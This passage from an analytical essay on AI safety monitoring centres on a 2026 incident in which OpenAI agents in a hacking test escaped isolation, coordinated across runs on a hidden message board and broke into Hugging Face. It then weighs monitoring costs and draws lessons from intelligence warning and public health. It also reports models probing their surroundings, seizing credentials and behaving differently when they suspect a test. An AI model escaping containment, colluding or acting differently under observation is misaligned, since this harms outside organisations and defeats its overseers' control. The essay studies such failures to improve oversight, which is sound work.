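Hindsight also makes checks look quicker than they were. Testing whether a model can tell where a photo was taken might take a few hours, but only somebody who already knew the answer would have run that test alone. At three hours each, quick checks of all 200 candidates would take 600 hours, two-thirds of the 900 hours of expert time in the earlier example. In the flattery case, we know that testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out badly, but OpenAI has not published how often they felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, we can't tell how much weight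 their unease deserved.

Forecasting contests suffer less from this problem because participants commit to their predictions in advance and the organisers publish the errors in both directions. That is how we know forecasters overestimated hydrogen technology and the 2025 software scores but underestimated mathematics. For much the same reason, Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* urged experts in 2023 to register their predictions for the next two years. Writing down a number may also improve judgement. Steinhardt found that experts' formal forecasts for 2023 were much better than he would have expected from his informal conversations the year before.

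Safety teams could keep a similar record of the abilities they decide not to monitor, with the reason, a rough probability of serious harm and a date to review the decision. Each year, they could test a random sample of these abilities. A sample of 20 from the 180 in the example would have only a one in nine chance of including the dangerous one, so this would be a poor way to catch rare threats. But the team would learn how often its assumptions about models were out of date, and could count its correct decisions as well as its mistakes.

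## The 2026 Hugging Face breach: warnings seen and not acted on

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been tracking the right capability, hacking, since 2023, but it paid much less attention to what the models did during the test. Several groups of staff saw signs of trouble before the breach.

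### What staff saw

Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI, which published a long technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | Who received the warning | What they saw | How they understood it | What happened to the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | They did not yet grasp the wider implications | Work continued |
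| 27 June | On-call staff, through an automated alert | Suspicious network activity, which they traced to a hacking test | No need to stop the run | The run continued |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after a shared software service failed | Agents had taken control of the service | A security breach in one service | They resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Security staff, through an automated alert | Unusual activity involving internal credentials | Unexpected model behaviour, which they linked to Hugging Face the next day | OpenAI stopped them |

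The sighting in late May gave OpenAI the most time to act, about six weeks. Unauthorised internet access was serious in itself, because the hacking tests ran on the same research infrastructure and depended on its isolation. For these tests, OpenAI switches off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it can measure a model's full hacking ability. This leaves isolation as the main protection, and OpenAI's first disclosure said the tests ran in a "highly isolated environment". An agent that could reach the internet from there had already got past that protection.

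On 27 June, the on-call staff correctly traced the alert to agents that were using the message board and moving through the network. They advised that the run could continue, and OpenAI reports this decision without explaining it. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so staff may have taken the activity as a sign that the test was working. It might have helped to have a simple rule to stop the run if an agent attacked anything other than its assigned target.

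The responders on 5 July acted more firmly. They took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to its maker. But the day after the tests resumed, agents were back on the internet. The leaders of the response hadn't understood that agents were communicating across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, although two other groups had seen the message board. Anyone who knew about all three episodes would have had good reason to doubt that one repair was enough.

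After the break-in, OpenAI took another week to discover its part in it. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected.

Outside researchers later found an even earlier sign. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses Two Months Before* (2026) reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face on 13 May. He believes OpenAI could have prevented the July breach if it had noticed. That is possible, but neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the May activity was part of the later attack. Noticing the probing would have warned OpenAI about its agents' behavior, but not about an attack in progress.

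OpenAI accepts some of this criticism. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response"; in its shorter account, it writes "should" instead of "could". It is still reviewing how its procedures shaped the response. Nobody outside the company has confirmed its history of the warnings. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at its offices, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own investigation were outside its scope.

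### Employees who questioned the monitoring

Two employees had warned top executives months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time.

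凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), a Chinese account of the same reporting, adds that the employees saw no extra security measures as a result of their warnings. Staff said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. According to 杨's *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), a company spokesperson responded that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns.

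Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that employees began complaining about security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took their complaints to senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The employees mainly feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get hold of OpenAI's technology. Their complaints are evidence that security had a low priority, but the employees did not predict that a model would break out.

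### Which work OpenAI monitored

OpenAI already used automated monitors to check models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work, for signs of misbehaviour. The monitors covered many of its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. OpenAI considered these its "highest-risk workloads" because they could combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The monitors did not cover every run in which a model could use tools, or the tests that led to the breach.

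This had some logic, since an employee's coding agent works on the company's real systems, while a model taking a test is supposed to be sealed off from them. But this test was meant to measure how well OpenAI's models could defeat computer security. The better they did, the less OpenAI could rely on the isolation that made the test seem low-risk. OpenAI had removed the filters and left out the monitors, so containment depended almost entirely on the kind of barriers the models were learning to break.

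An internal OpenAI research model led most of the attack. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, and OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never intended to release it.

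An unreleased model can easily escape attention because many safety rules take effect at release. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, but only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development. Similarly, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies once a company has put a model on the market, so it may not cover one that stays in the laboratory.

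Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected an incident of this kind, so OpenAI can't easily claim that nobody could have foreseen it. But a general expectation that some model will eventually escape doesn't help a team decide which runs to watch.

Pachocki's explanation and the executives' reported reply suggest different remedies. If OpenAI simply misjudged the model, better measurements might have led it to monitor the tests. But they might have changed nothing if the release schedule was the reason it didn't. Both could be true, since people with a deadline have a reason to accept an estimate that lets them continue.

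### How Astra changed the priorities

Soon after discovering the breach, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Astra was an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI based this conclusion on a few days of evaluations and expert opinion, and announced it on 7 August.

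OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It gave safety and alignment research priority when it moved work into more secure environments, but many Astra workloads were still waiting on 18 August. Mia Glaese, who leads safety work at OpenAI, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Axios reported that OpenAI told reporters it was tightening its standards both because of the breach and because its models were becoming more capable.

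OpenAI also replaced its list of high-risk workloads with a much broader rule. The new rule required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, after putting these requirements in place.

OpenAI confirmed in its 1 September announcement, "Path to Astra", that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown flaws in both.

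OpenAI took more than three weeks to go from suspicion to a firm finding, but it tightened its controls at the start because it already had a threshold for hacking ability. The on-call staff on 27 June also faced an unclear danger but let the run continue. A rule for what to do when in doubt might have protected Hugging Face better than a more precise measurement of the model's abilities.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The research model had therefore never received that rating, even though it led a real break-in that no person had directed. OpenAI can reasonably say that one break-in doesn't establish an ability to defeat many well-protected systems, which the first of its two definitions of Critical requires. But a team that waits for that much evidence before securing its own tests may get it from a real attack on another organization.

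OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in September. At the end of that month, the Chinese news site ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models and would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Whether better triage would have caught it

One reading of the breach is that OpenAI was right to concentrate on its riskiest work but misjudged which work that was, since a hacking test with the filters off should have ranked near the top. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argues in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) that OpenAI relied too much on an assessment made at the start of the test. He would have the tester reconsider whether the task should continue whenever a long-running agent gains a new ability or tool. Under that rule, unexpected internet access would have led to a review in May.

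OpenAI could also have used its own records to decide which runs to watch. Before the breach, 198 of the test's 898 tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model, and the people who made the test had warned that some might be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion when OpenAI let them reason for longer. If OpenAI had monitored only long attempts at the unsolved tasks, which were less than a quarter of the test, it would probably have seen much of the activity.

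This approach needs little computing power. If full monitoring adds 20% to the computing power a task uses, applying it to a fifth of the work adds about 4% to the total. The company would also need skilled people to review the ranking as models and tasks change, and would sometimes lose a few days of testing to a false alarm. Stopping the run on 27 June would have delayed some results, but that delay would have been minor compared with what followed. Still, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless before judging the staff who let the run continue.

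The first signs came from ordinary training tasks, not hacking tests. In May, agents began to look for ways around their restrictions during tasks such as completing a spreadsheet that depended on files they could not open. A team that ranked its monitoring work by the danger of the subject would have put spreadsheets near the bottom. Such a ranking also depends on an estimate of how capable the model is, and Pachocki admits that OpenAI's estimate was too low. A team that underestimates a model monitors it less, and so has fewer chances to discover the mistake.

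Problems can also build up slowly across work that looks safe. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. OpenAI measured this increase only afterwards. Checking a few suspicious runs earlier might have turned up some examples, but staff would have struggled to see the trend without monitoring the whole training run.

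### What it costs to monitor everything

The other reading is that choosing which runs to monitor becomes a mistake once models are this capable, because any run with tools could become dangerous. OpenAI has moved a long way towards this view. Its new system starts with detectors that use little compute and check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions and reasoning. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour.

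OpenAI's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers, inference being the work of running a model to produce answers or actions. That is not 20% of all OpenAI's computing, although The Next Web calls it "a fifth of the machine". If a training run used 600 units of computing for inference and 400 for updating the model, monitoring would add about 120 units, increasing the total by 12%. The share varies a lot between workloads. thezvi quotes Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI has "shifted a lot of compute" to monitoring and alignment research.

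That is a lot of computing, even compared with the August pause. If a company has a fixed number of computers and uses them only for monitored inference, an extra 20% for monitoring takes a sixth of its capacity. Over a year, that comes to two months of work, more than four times as long as the two-week pause. The comparison leaves out the longer hold on OpenAI's largest run and the cost of rebuilding its systems. Even so, a company that considered only its own schedule might decide to monitor less and accept an occasional breach. Hugging Face had no say in how much OpenAI monitored, which is a good reason for regulators and other companies to care about it.

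Staff time could become scarce before computing power does. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 runs a day, and one in a thousand produces a false alarm serious enough to page someone. If each of these 100 alarms takes half an hour to investigate, staff will spend 50 hours a day on them. Reducing the false-alarm rate to one in ten thousand would cut this to five hours, but the detectors would probably miss more real problems. More alerts could also make staff more likely to see one and not act on it, as the on-call staff did in June.

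OpenAI responded by changing what happens when staff are unsure. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff it pages can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the run. This removes much of the discretion that allowed the June test to continue, but it also means OpenAI will sometimes interrupt harmless research. OpenAI uses similar monitoring in the released version of Astra and warns that it may stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks that have no obvious connection to hacking.

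OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them under the new rule. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after the breach, when it knew what the activity looked like, and the next incident may look different.

Good behaviour in a test is a weak reason to exempt a model from monitoring. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting targets outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that in the Institute's own simulation, Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests may have measured different things, but a company that relied on the first result alone could have decided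 that Astra needed less monitoring.

Broad monitoring therefore seems worth its cost for capable models that can use tools, at least until developers have better evidence that their test environments can contain them. OpenAI's rule still leaves out models it considers less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it depends on the kind of capability estimate that was wrong in July. Running only the cheap detectors on those models could reveal when OpenAI had underestimated one.

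## What intelligence analysis offers: indicator lists and the study of surprise attacks

OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach and dealt with each one separately. Intelligence services have made the same mistake for much longer, and thousands of people have sometimes died as a result. After the Second World War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning to avoid it. Cynthia Grabo, who worked in US intelligence from 1942 to 1980, wrote a classified textbook on the method in the early 1970s, and an unclassified version appeared as *Anticipating Surprise* (2002).

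### How an indicator list works

Analysts start with an event they fear and work backwards. An army planning to cross a defended canal, for example, would need bridging equipment near the water, a stock of ammunition, protection from enemy aircraft, and troops who are not on leave. Analysts work out how each preparation would look from outside. Bridging equipment is visible in aerial photographs, and an intercepted phone call might mention cancelled leave. The intelligence service lists these observable signs and assigns a particular unit or agent to look for each one. It also decides in advance how much evidence is enough to alert the people who can order a response.

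Grabo distinguishes an indicator, which is a step an adversary might take before attacking, from an indication, which is evidence that the adversary is taking it. For example, moving bridges to a canal is an indicator, and a photograph of the bridges there is an indication. With this distinction, analysts don't mistake a long list of worries for evidence.

Analysts build an indicator list from general logic, what they know of the adversary's military doctrine, and what the adversary did in its last real crisis. Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace observing a real crisis. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, analysts revised their Soviet lists to match what they had seen.

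She also wrote that ticking off items on a list "has never produced warning, and it never will". Even a great mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the steps on a full list, and collectors will detect fewer still. If a list has 100 items, an attack involves 30 of them and collectors notice a third of those, an analyst would see only ten before a war. Indicators are also an unreliable guide to when an attack will come. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August had been waiting at the border since early May.

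Grabo put more trust in a chronology, a running record of every odd event, rumour and unexplained movement, ordered by when each happened rather than when the report arrived. Events that seemed unrelated may then form a pattern. In 1962, the analysts studying the Soviet Union and Berlin worked largely apart from those studying Latin America until almost the moment the United States found Soviet missiles in Cuba. A shared chronology might have brought their puzzling observations together. It might also have helped at OpenAI, where different groups saw different parts of what the agents were doing.

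A correct assessment achieves nothing if the analyst doesn't pass it on. Grabo gives the example of the Korean War, in which American forces detected Chinese troops in Korea in late October 1950. On 15 November, an intelligence committee gave what she considers a substantial warning of a major Chinese intervention, but nobody halted the American advance, and the main Chinese offensive began on 26 November. National Intelligence University (2024), which trains American intelligence officers, likewise treats warning as communication meant to prompt a response.

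### Israel in October 1973

At about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Reservists made up 80% of the Israeli army, so its defence plans depended on having time to call them up. Military intelligence was supposed to give at least two days' notice, and had promised in writing that five or six days' notice was much more likely. It warned of war at about 4.30 that morning, and expected the attack to come four hours later than it did.

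The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, blamed this mainly on a fixed assumption that Israelis called "the conception". According to the conception, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

The assumption came from a very good source. *Enigma*, Bruce Riedel's detailed history for Brookings, describes how Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of Egypt's former president, sold secret documents to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Marwan reported that President Anwar Sadat believed he needed long-range bombers and Scud missiles before he could fight. Israeli analysts in effect gave these two items more weight than everything else they might observe. As long as Egypt lacked them, the analysts assumed that any other apparent preparation for war had a different explanation.

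Then Sadat changed his requirements. After April 1973, Marwan reported that Sadat thought anti-aircraft missiles would give his army enough cover to cross the Suez Canal and advance about five miles. In August the Soviet Union supplied the Scuds as well. Israeli analysts kept the old assumption, partly because they were sure Egypt would lose a war. But Sadat did not need to win one because, as Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains, holding some territory for a few days could be enough to make the superpowers intervene and force negotiations.

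Riedel records how officials dealt with the evidence that arrived in the last two weeks:

| Date | What Israel learned | How officials explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan said Syria's army was in position to attack and Egypt would probably cooperate | Too vague, and probably guesswork |
| 30 September | The CIA passed on a report that five Syrian divisions were ready | Alarmist |
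| From 1 October | Egypt called up reserves and moved ammunition to the canal | A military exercise |
| 3 October | Syria had 850 tanks near the front, up from 250 six months before | Syrian fear of an Israeli attack after an air battle in September |
| 5 October | Soviet aircraft began evacuating the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers | Some concern, but still a "low probability" of war |

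Most of these explanations were believable on their own, but judging the signs one at a time could hide a serious risk of war. Suppose the chance of war is 1% before any signs appear, and each of the five signs is three times as likely before an attack as in normal times. An analyst who considers each sign separately, starting again from 1% each time, will never put the chance of war above about 3%, while one who combines all five, treating them as independent, will put it at 71%. The true figure would be lower because the real signs overlapped. One exercise could account for both the reserves and the ammunition, although it gave the Soviet Union no reason to send families home.

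The commission's second finding was that the army had no detailed plan for holding both fronts with its regular forces after a surprise attack. The army had relied on military intelligence's promise to give enough warning, and the commission found no grounds for that promise. This fault matters at least as much for AI. A developer that relies on an alert threshold to give it time to build safeguards takes a similar risk, and needs some protection that works if the alert never comes.

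Israel did take one useful precaution. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, doubted that war was coming but thought King Hussein's warning justified a modest response. He visited the Syrian front and sent extra tanks, which Riedel credits with saving the position there. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings succeed or fail by degrees, and this one partly succeeded.

Historians still dispute how much the fixed assumption explains. Oren questions the commission's account in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War*. The Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph thinks leaders trusted a secret listening tool too much, according to the Wilson Quarterly (2014). Rezk finds in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur 'intelligence failure'* that British and American agencies understood Sadat's intentions well and mainly misjudged what his army could do. If Rezk is right, those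 agencies' error was closer to the one AI evaluators make when they underestimate what a model can do.

### Pearl Harbor and the limits of reform

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the research organisation RAND, studied the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor and separated the evidence into signals, which pointed to the attack, and noise, the irrelevant or misleading information around them. According to the publisher's summary of her book *Pearl Harbor*, the signals were scattered among several government agencies, and nobody at the centre put them together. Some reports pointed to a Japanese move southward or into Siberia. According to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, earlier false alarms had also made the United States less alert, and planners struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win.

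Bringing all the evidence together in one place addresses the problem of scattered evidence at Pearl Harbor, but it can create another. Israel had centralized much of its evidence before the surprise attack of 1973, and only military intelligence assessed it, so that agency's mistake became the government's mistake. Similarly, if a safety team's cyber, biology and autonomy groups all report to one analyst, that analyst can see the whole pattern, but everyone then depends on the analyst's assumptions.

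Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reforms cannot eliminate such failures because many of their causes are dilemmas. His footnotes describe two mistakes for which a rule that corrected either would have encouraged the other. In 1973, officials trusted careful analysis about Israel and disregarded the raw warnings. The next year, American leaders misread a crisis in Cyprus partly because they paid attention to the latest raw reports instead of careful analysis.

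Betts places most of the blame on leaders, who often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He also explains why a warning service's record can mislead. He quotes a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950, rejected every prediction of war, and boasted that he "was only wrong twice". If we count one prediction a year, he was right about 96% of the time but missed both world wars. Conversely, a good warning will appear to have been wrong if the enemy cancels the attack because it has lost the advantage of surprise.

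The argument is a convincing reply to anyone who promises to end surprises. It is a weaker reason not to try to reduce them, because an intelligence service that misses one attack in four is much better than one that misses three in four.

### Why people discount alerts

False alarms can far outnumber real dangers, as the earlier example of a quick screen showed, which affects how much people trust each alert. Suppose a team watches 1,000 cases, of which 20 (2%) are real dangers. Its indicator catches 80% of those, giving 16 correct alerts, but also goes off in 5% of the 980 harmless cases, giving 49 false ones. Only about 25% of the 65 alerts are correct.

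People who receive these alerts can lose faith in them quickly. There is a 43% chance that the first three will all be false, even though the indicator is working as designed. After three false alerts, someone will probably have suggested turning the indicator off.

Something like this happened in Israel. In April 1973, Marwan warned that war would begin in mid-May. Military intelligence disagreed, the army called up some reserves anyway, and no attack came. According to a CIA review of a book about Marwan, mobilising was extremely expensive, and Dayan stopped giving Marwan's reports much weight. The army's chief of staff, David Elazar, had taken the danger in May more seriously than the intelligence officers did. Betts cites a scholar who heard that Elazar could no longer argue effectively against them in October. Meanwhile, Egypt had become readier to attack because it had left much of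 its artillery and bridging equipment near the canal.

An indicator with a low hit rate can still be useful. In the example, answering all 65 alerts is worthwhile if a timely response to a real danger saves more than about four times the cost of one response. If a second indicator of the same quality also goes off, and its errors are independent of the first one's, the chance of real danger rises from 25% to 84%. This favours starting with a cheap response and saving expensive measures until a second indicator goes off.

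Waiting for the second sign also has a downside. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Pate-Cornell (2015) treat the analyst's central decision as whether to raise the alarm now or wait until the situation is clearer. The answer depends on how likely the danger was to begin with and whether the signals are independent.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Most proposed remedies try to stop analysts from explaining away evidence. Betts and the Brookings writers use past cases to argue for or against these remedies, but such cases can only show how a technique might have helped, not how often it does.

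One technique is to check key assumptions. Analysts write down what they are taking for granted and hold a separate meeting, with outsiders present, to challenge it. According to the Brookings paper, such a meeting in 1973 would probably have led Israel to reconsider what Sadat would count as a victory. That is plausible, but it is a judgment made in hindsight, with the wrong assumption already known. A team in the middle of events might have twenty assumptions and no idea which to question. It would help to write beside each one what evidence would show that it no longer held. Israel's list could have included a report that Sadat had stopped waiting for bombers, which Marwan did supply.

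Analysts can also compare competing hypotheses by judging how well each piece of evidence fits each possible explanation. Troop movements fitted both an exercise and a war, so they could not show which was more likely, but the Soviet evacuation fitted a war much better. The Brookings paper gives a successful example from 1967. Israel's intelligence chief, Aharon Yariv, had assumed that Egypt was too busy with a war in Yemen to fight Israel, but he kept an alternative in mind and changed his assessment a few days before war broke out. This is only weak support for the method, because it is a single case chosen by people who recommend it.

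A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe their own case. Betts calls this and several other popular remedies mixed blessings because they solve old problems but create new ones. One likely problem is that colleagues learn to ignore a person whose job is to disagree. He also warns that when leaders invite several experts to debate, bad arguments gain strength along with good ones, and leaders who are not experts struggle to choose between them. Grabo wanted leaders to hear the real dissenters because she had found that the most accurate judgements in a crisis often came from a minority inside each agency.

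Real disagreement requires analysts who think independently, and adding a second organisation doesn't guarantee that. American agencies had their own evidence in 1973, which an official review later called "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), they still concluded that no attack was coming, partly because they found it hard to disagree with Israel's judgement of its own security. An outside evaluator that relies on a developer's threat models could likewise repeat the developer's mistakes.

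Scoring forecasts afterwards gives the clearest feedback, as the AI forecasting tournaments showed. A common score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The Foreign Office researcher, who in effect said 0% every year, would score 0.043. A colleague who said 30% in the two war years and 3% in all the others would score 0.022, about half that. The score therefore shows the weakness of always predicting no war, even though that prediction was right in 96% of years. But with only two wars in 47 years, the colleague might have been lucky.

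### Indicator lists for AI

The most direct attempt to apply this method to AI comes from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a state in which human operators can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does outside its authorised limits. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. The evidence for these determines a warning level:

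| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems in use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fail and corrections don't work, with harm on a large scale |

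A common scale could help technical staff and leaders agree in advance on what would count as serious. It also keeps Grabo's distinction between expected behaviour and evidence that it is happening. However, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that all seven indicators have already appeared, in experiments and in systems in use. We therefore no longer learn much from whether an indicator is present, and how often it appears and how serious it is matter more. A count of incidents can be a poor guide to either. If companies run twice as many AI agents and the agents misbehave at the same rate, incidents will double even though no agent has become more dangerous.

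The lower levels are also based on the assumption that a sign seen in a test is less worrying than one seen in a product. The Hugging Face breach began in a test but harmed a real company, so it could count as Level 1 because of where it started or resemble Level 4 because of what it did.

The institute has since applied its list to Claude Mythos Preview. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, matched behaviours in Anthropic's system card for the model to five of the seven indicators. For example, they counted searching for login credentials as unauthorised acquisition of resources, and shutting down more jobs than the user had asked for as pursuing the wrong goal.

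These indicators are broader than Grabo's. "Deception" is a kind of behaviour, whereas "moves bridges to the canal" is a step towards a particular event. A list closer to hers would begin with a specific event, such as a model copying itself to a computer its developer does not control. To do this, the model would need access to its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a route out of the network, somewhere to run, and a way to start the copy. The developer's security staff could look for the first two in their logs, and cloud companies could watch for the third. The developer could also decide in advance to report any two of these signs in the same week to its chief executive.

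*Precursory Capabilities* (2025), by the British AI safety organisation Apollo Research, moves towards this approach by proposing to look for abilities that emerge earlier, to make existing capability thresholds easier to apply. Working backwards from a feared event to its early signs is harder when people disagree about what the event is. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* points out that "loss of control" appears in laws, company policies and the EU's code of practice, yet policymakers have no shared definition they can act on.

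### Where the comparison fails

Grabo's method works because an attacker has a plan. Every army has to supply its troops, move or alert them, and give an order before it attacks, so analysts can infer the steps even when they can't see the plan. A new ability that a model gains in training may be unplanned and may not follow any necessary sequence of visible steps. The method is better suited to deliberate misuse of a model, since a criminal group or a weapons programme still has to obtain materials, recruit people and test what it makes.

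AI testers can create the situation they are worried about and observe what happens next, which Grabo could not do with a Soviet invasion. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage and found that it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, although it had not started any unprompted in the institute's tests. Developers can repeat such experiments as often as their resources allow.

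Test results may still mislead safety teams. Egypt hid its attack behind an exercise, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test. Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that governments should rely less on testing before release and more on gradual release and live monitoring.

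AI safety teams also have few past disasters to learn from. The alert calculation depends on knowing that an indicator catches 80% of real dangers. If there had been five serious AI incidents and the indicator had caught four, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Near misses would provide more data, but only if companies recorded and shared them. For now, the numbers in any AI warning system are mostly judgement, and a team should write them down as guesses it expects to revise.

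The last difference is that the organisation watching for danger is often the one building the model. Israel's experience shows the risk of having the same people run an operation and judge it. After 1973, the Agranat Commission's reforms gave Mossad the job of challenging military intelligence with its own analysis. But in Lebanon in 1982, Mossad also managed Israel's alliance with a Christian militia, the Phalangists, and came to trust them. The head of military intelligence did not want to clash with Mossad or the defence minister, so he did not stress the danger, and the militia massacred Palestinian civilians in two refugee camps. Riedel concludes that the commission's remedy had failed.

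An AI developer that earns money from a model has a similar reason to think well of it, which strengthens the case for separating testers from the people who decide whether to release it. But a developer can also stop the training run, a kind of control that no intelligence service has over a foreign army.

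## What public health offers: priority pathogens, Disease X and event-based surveillance

A new virus has no plan, unlike an attacking army, and it may come from an animal that nobody was studying, so health officials have to prepare for threats they can't describe in advance. This makes their problem more like the one AI safety teams face. Health officials rank the diseases they know about, set aside money for one they don't, and collect rumours of outbreaks alongside official counts.

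### How WHO chooses priority diseases

When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, about 15 vaccines were in early development and none was ready. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases* (Bernasconi, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2019) reports that field trials took a year to start and that the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. In 2015 the World Health Organization (WHO) responded with its Research and Development Blueprint, a plan for having tests, drugs and vaccines ready sooner. Nobody could pay for research on every disease, so the plan needed a list of priorities.

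Si Mehand, Al-Shorbaji and colleagues (2018), in *The WHO R&D Blueprint*, describe how WHO drew up the 2018 list. It asked more than 90 experts to propose two diseases each, then to pick up to five that mattered most. The leading proposals joined the diseases already on the 2017 list. A committee met in February, removed four diseases that other programmes already covered, and compared the rest on 29 factors grouped under seven criteria:

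| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Spread from person to person | 23.87% |
| Severity, including the share of patients who die | 16.25% |
| Public health conditions in the affected area | 13.78% |
| Possible effects on society | 12.85% |
| Potential of the pathogen to evolve | 12.58% |
| Other factors, such as geographic range | 11.51% |
| Contact between people and infected animals | 9.16% |

The weights came from an online survey of experts, which isn't precise enough to justify giving them to two decimal places. But WHO set them separately from the scoring, which makes it harder for a committee to adjust them to favour a particular disease.

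The final list named Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, Ebola and Marburg, Lassa fever, MERS and SARS, Nipah and related viruses, Rift Valley fever, Zika, and "Disease X". WHO published the list unranked because the uncertainty ranges for many scores overlapped. The committee left three low-scoring diseases, including chikungunya, off the list but recorded that they needed more research, a category that resembles an AI developer's watch list.

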